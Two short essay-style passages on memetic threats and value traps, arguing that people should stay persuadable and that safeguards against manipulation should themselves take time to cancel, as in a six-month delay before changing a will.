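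People must also still be able to change their minds. One reader of the essay on memetic threats proposed measuring whether somebody could still be talked out of a value system, since a trap is dangerous mainly because nobody can leave it. Another proposed listening only to value systems that endorse continuing to listen, but admitted that subtler traps might pass this test. A community could apply the same test to its own rules and reject any limit that would stop people from hearing the case for ending it.

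A limit that people can cancel instantly offers little protection, because a manipulator can first persuade them to cancel it. Suppose a teacher has a rule that she must wait six months before signing a new will. If a trust persuaded her that the rule was silly, she could drop it and sign the same afternoon. The rule would protect her better if she also had to wait six months to cancel it.
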